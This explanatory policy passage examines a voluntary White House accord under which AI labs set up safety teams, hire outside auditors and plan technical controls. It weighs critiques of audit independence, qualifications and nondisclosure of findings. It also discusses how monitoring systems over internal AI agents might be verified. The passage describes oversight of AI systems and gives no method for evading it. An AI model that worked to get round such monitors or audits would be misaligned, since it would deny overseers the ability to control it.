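The accord had no dates until the White House announced the ones below on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates and notes that they remain voluntary.

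| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over model safety |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check whether the company is complying |

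A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The companies must also hire their auditors a month before they are required to have any minimum standards, so an auditor who starts promptly may have little to measure the controls against.

As Mascellino and Stan describe them, neither the four layers nor the five deadlines require a company to publish an auditor's findings or send them to the government. A company has to announce only its plan for technical controls. An audit could therefore satisfy the accord without the public or the government learning the result. Sending the findings to the board committee may still be useful, since directors can usually overrule a company's managers, which neither METR nor CAISI can do. Charnock and colleagues would also send serious concerns to the board, and then to a government body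 if the company did not resolve them.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both comply even if their audits differed greatly in quality. One might hire the firm that designed its controls, or agree a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Customers might still take a favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of auditors' work, with accreditation where appropriate.

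Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, so stricter rules of this kind would probably bring it business. But the gap in the accord is real, and Gyges raises a similar concern about METR. However, accreditation could favour large audit firms over small research groups that understand the models better.

Cotra has a more basic doubt about audits, which is that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are mostly too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Financial auditors, by contrast, can check a company's books against settled accounting rules. Cotra wants outside investigators to spend their time producing new evidence and publishing it. Auditors can still verify simpler things, such as whether a monitoring system covers every internal agent and whether staff respond to its alarms.

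Some laws already go further than the accord. Illinois requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its AI law. In the EU, companies that follow the Code of Practice send outside evaluators' reports to the AI Office. The accord says its measures may eventually belong in law, though Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed federal-style legislation that would include auditing and embedded evaluators.
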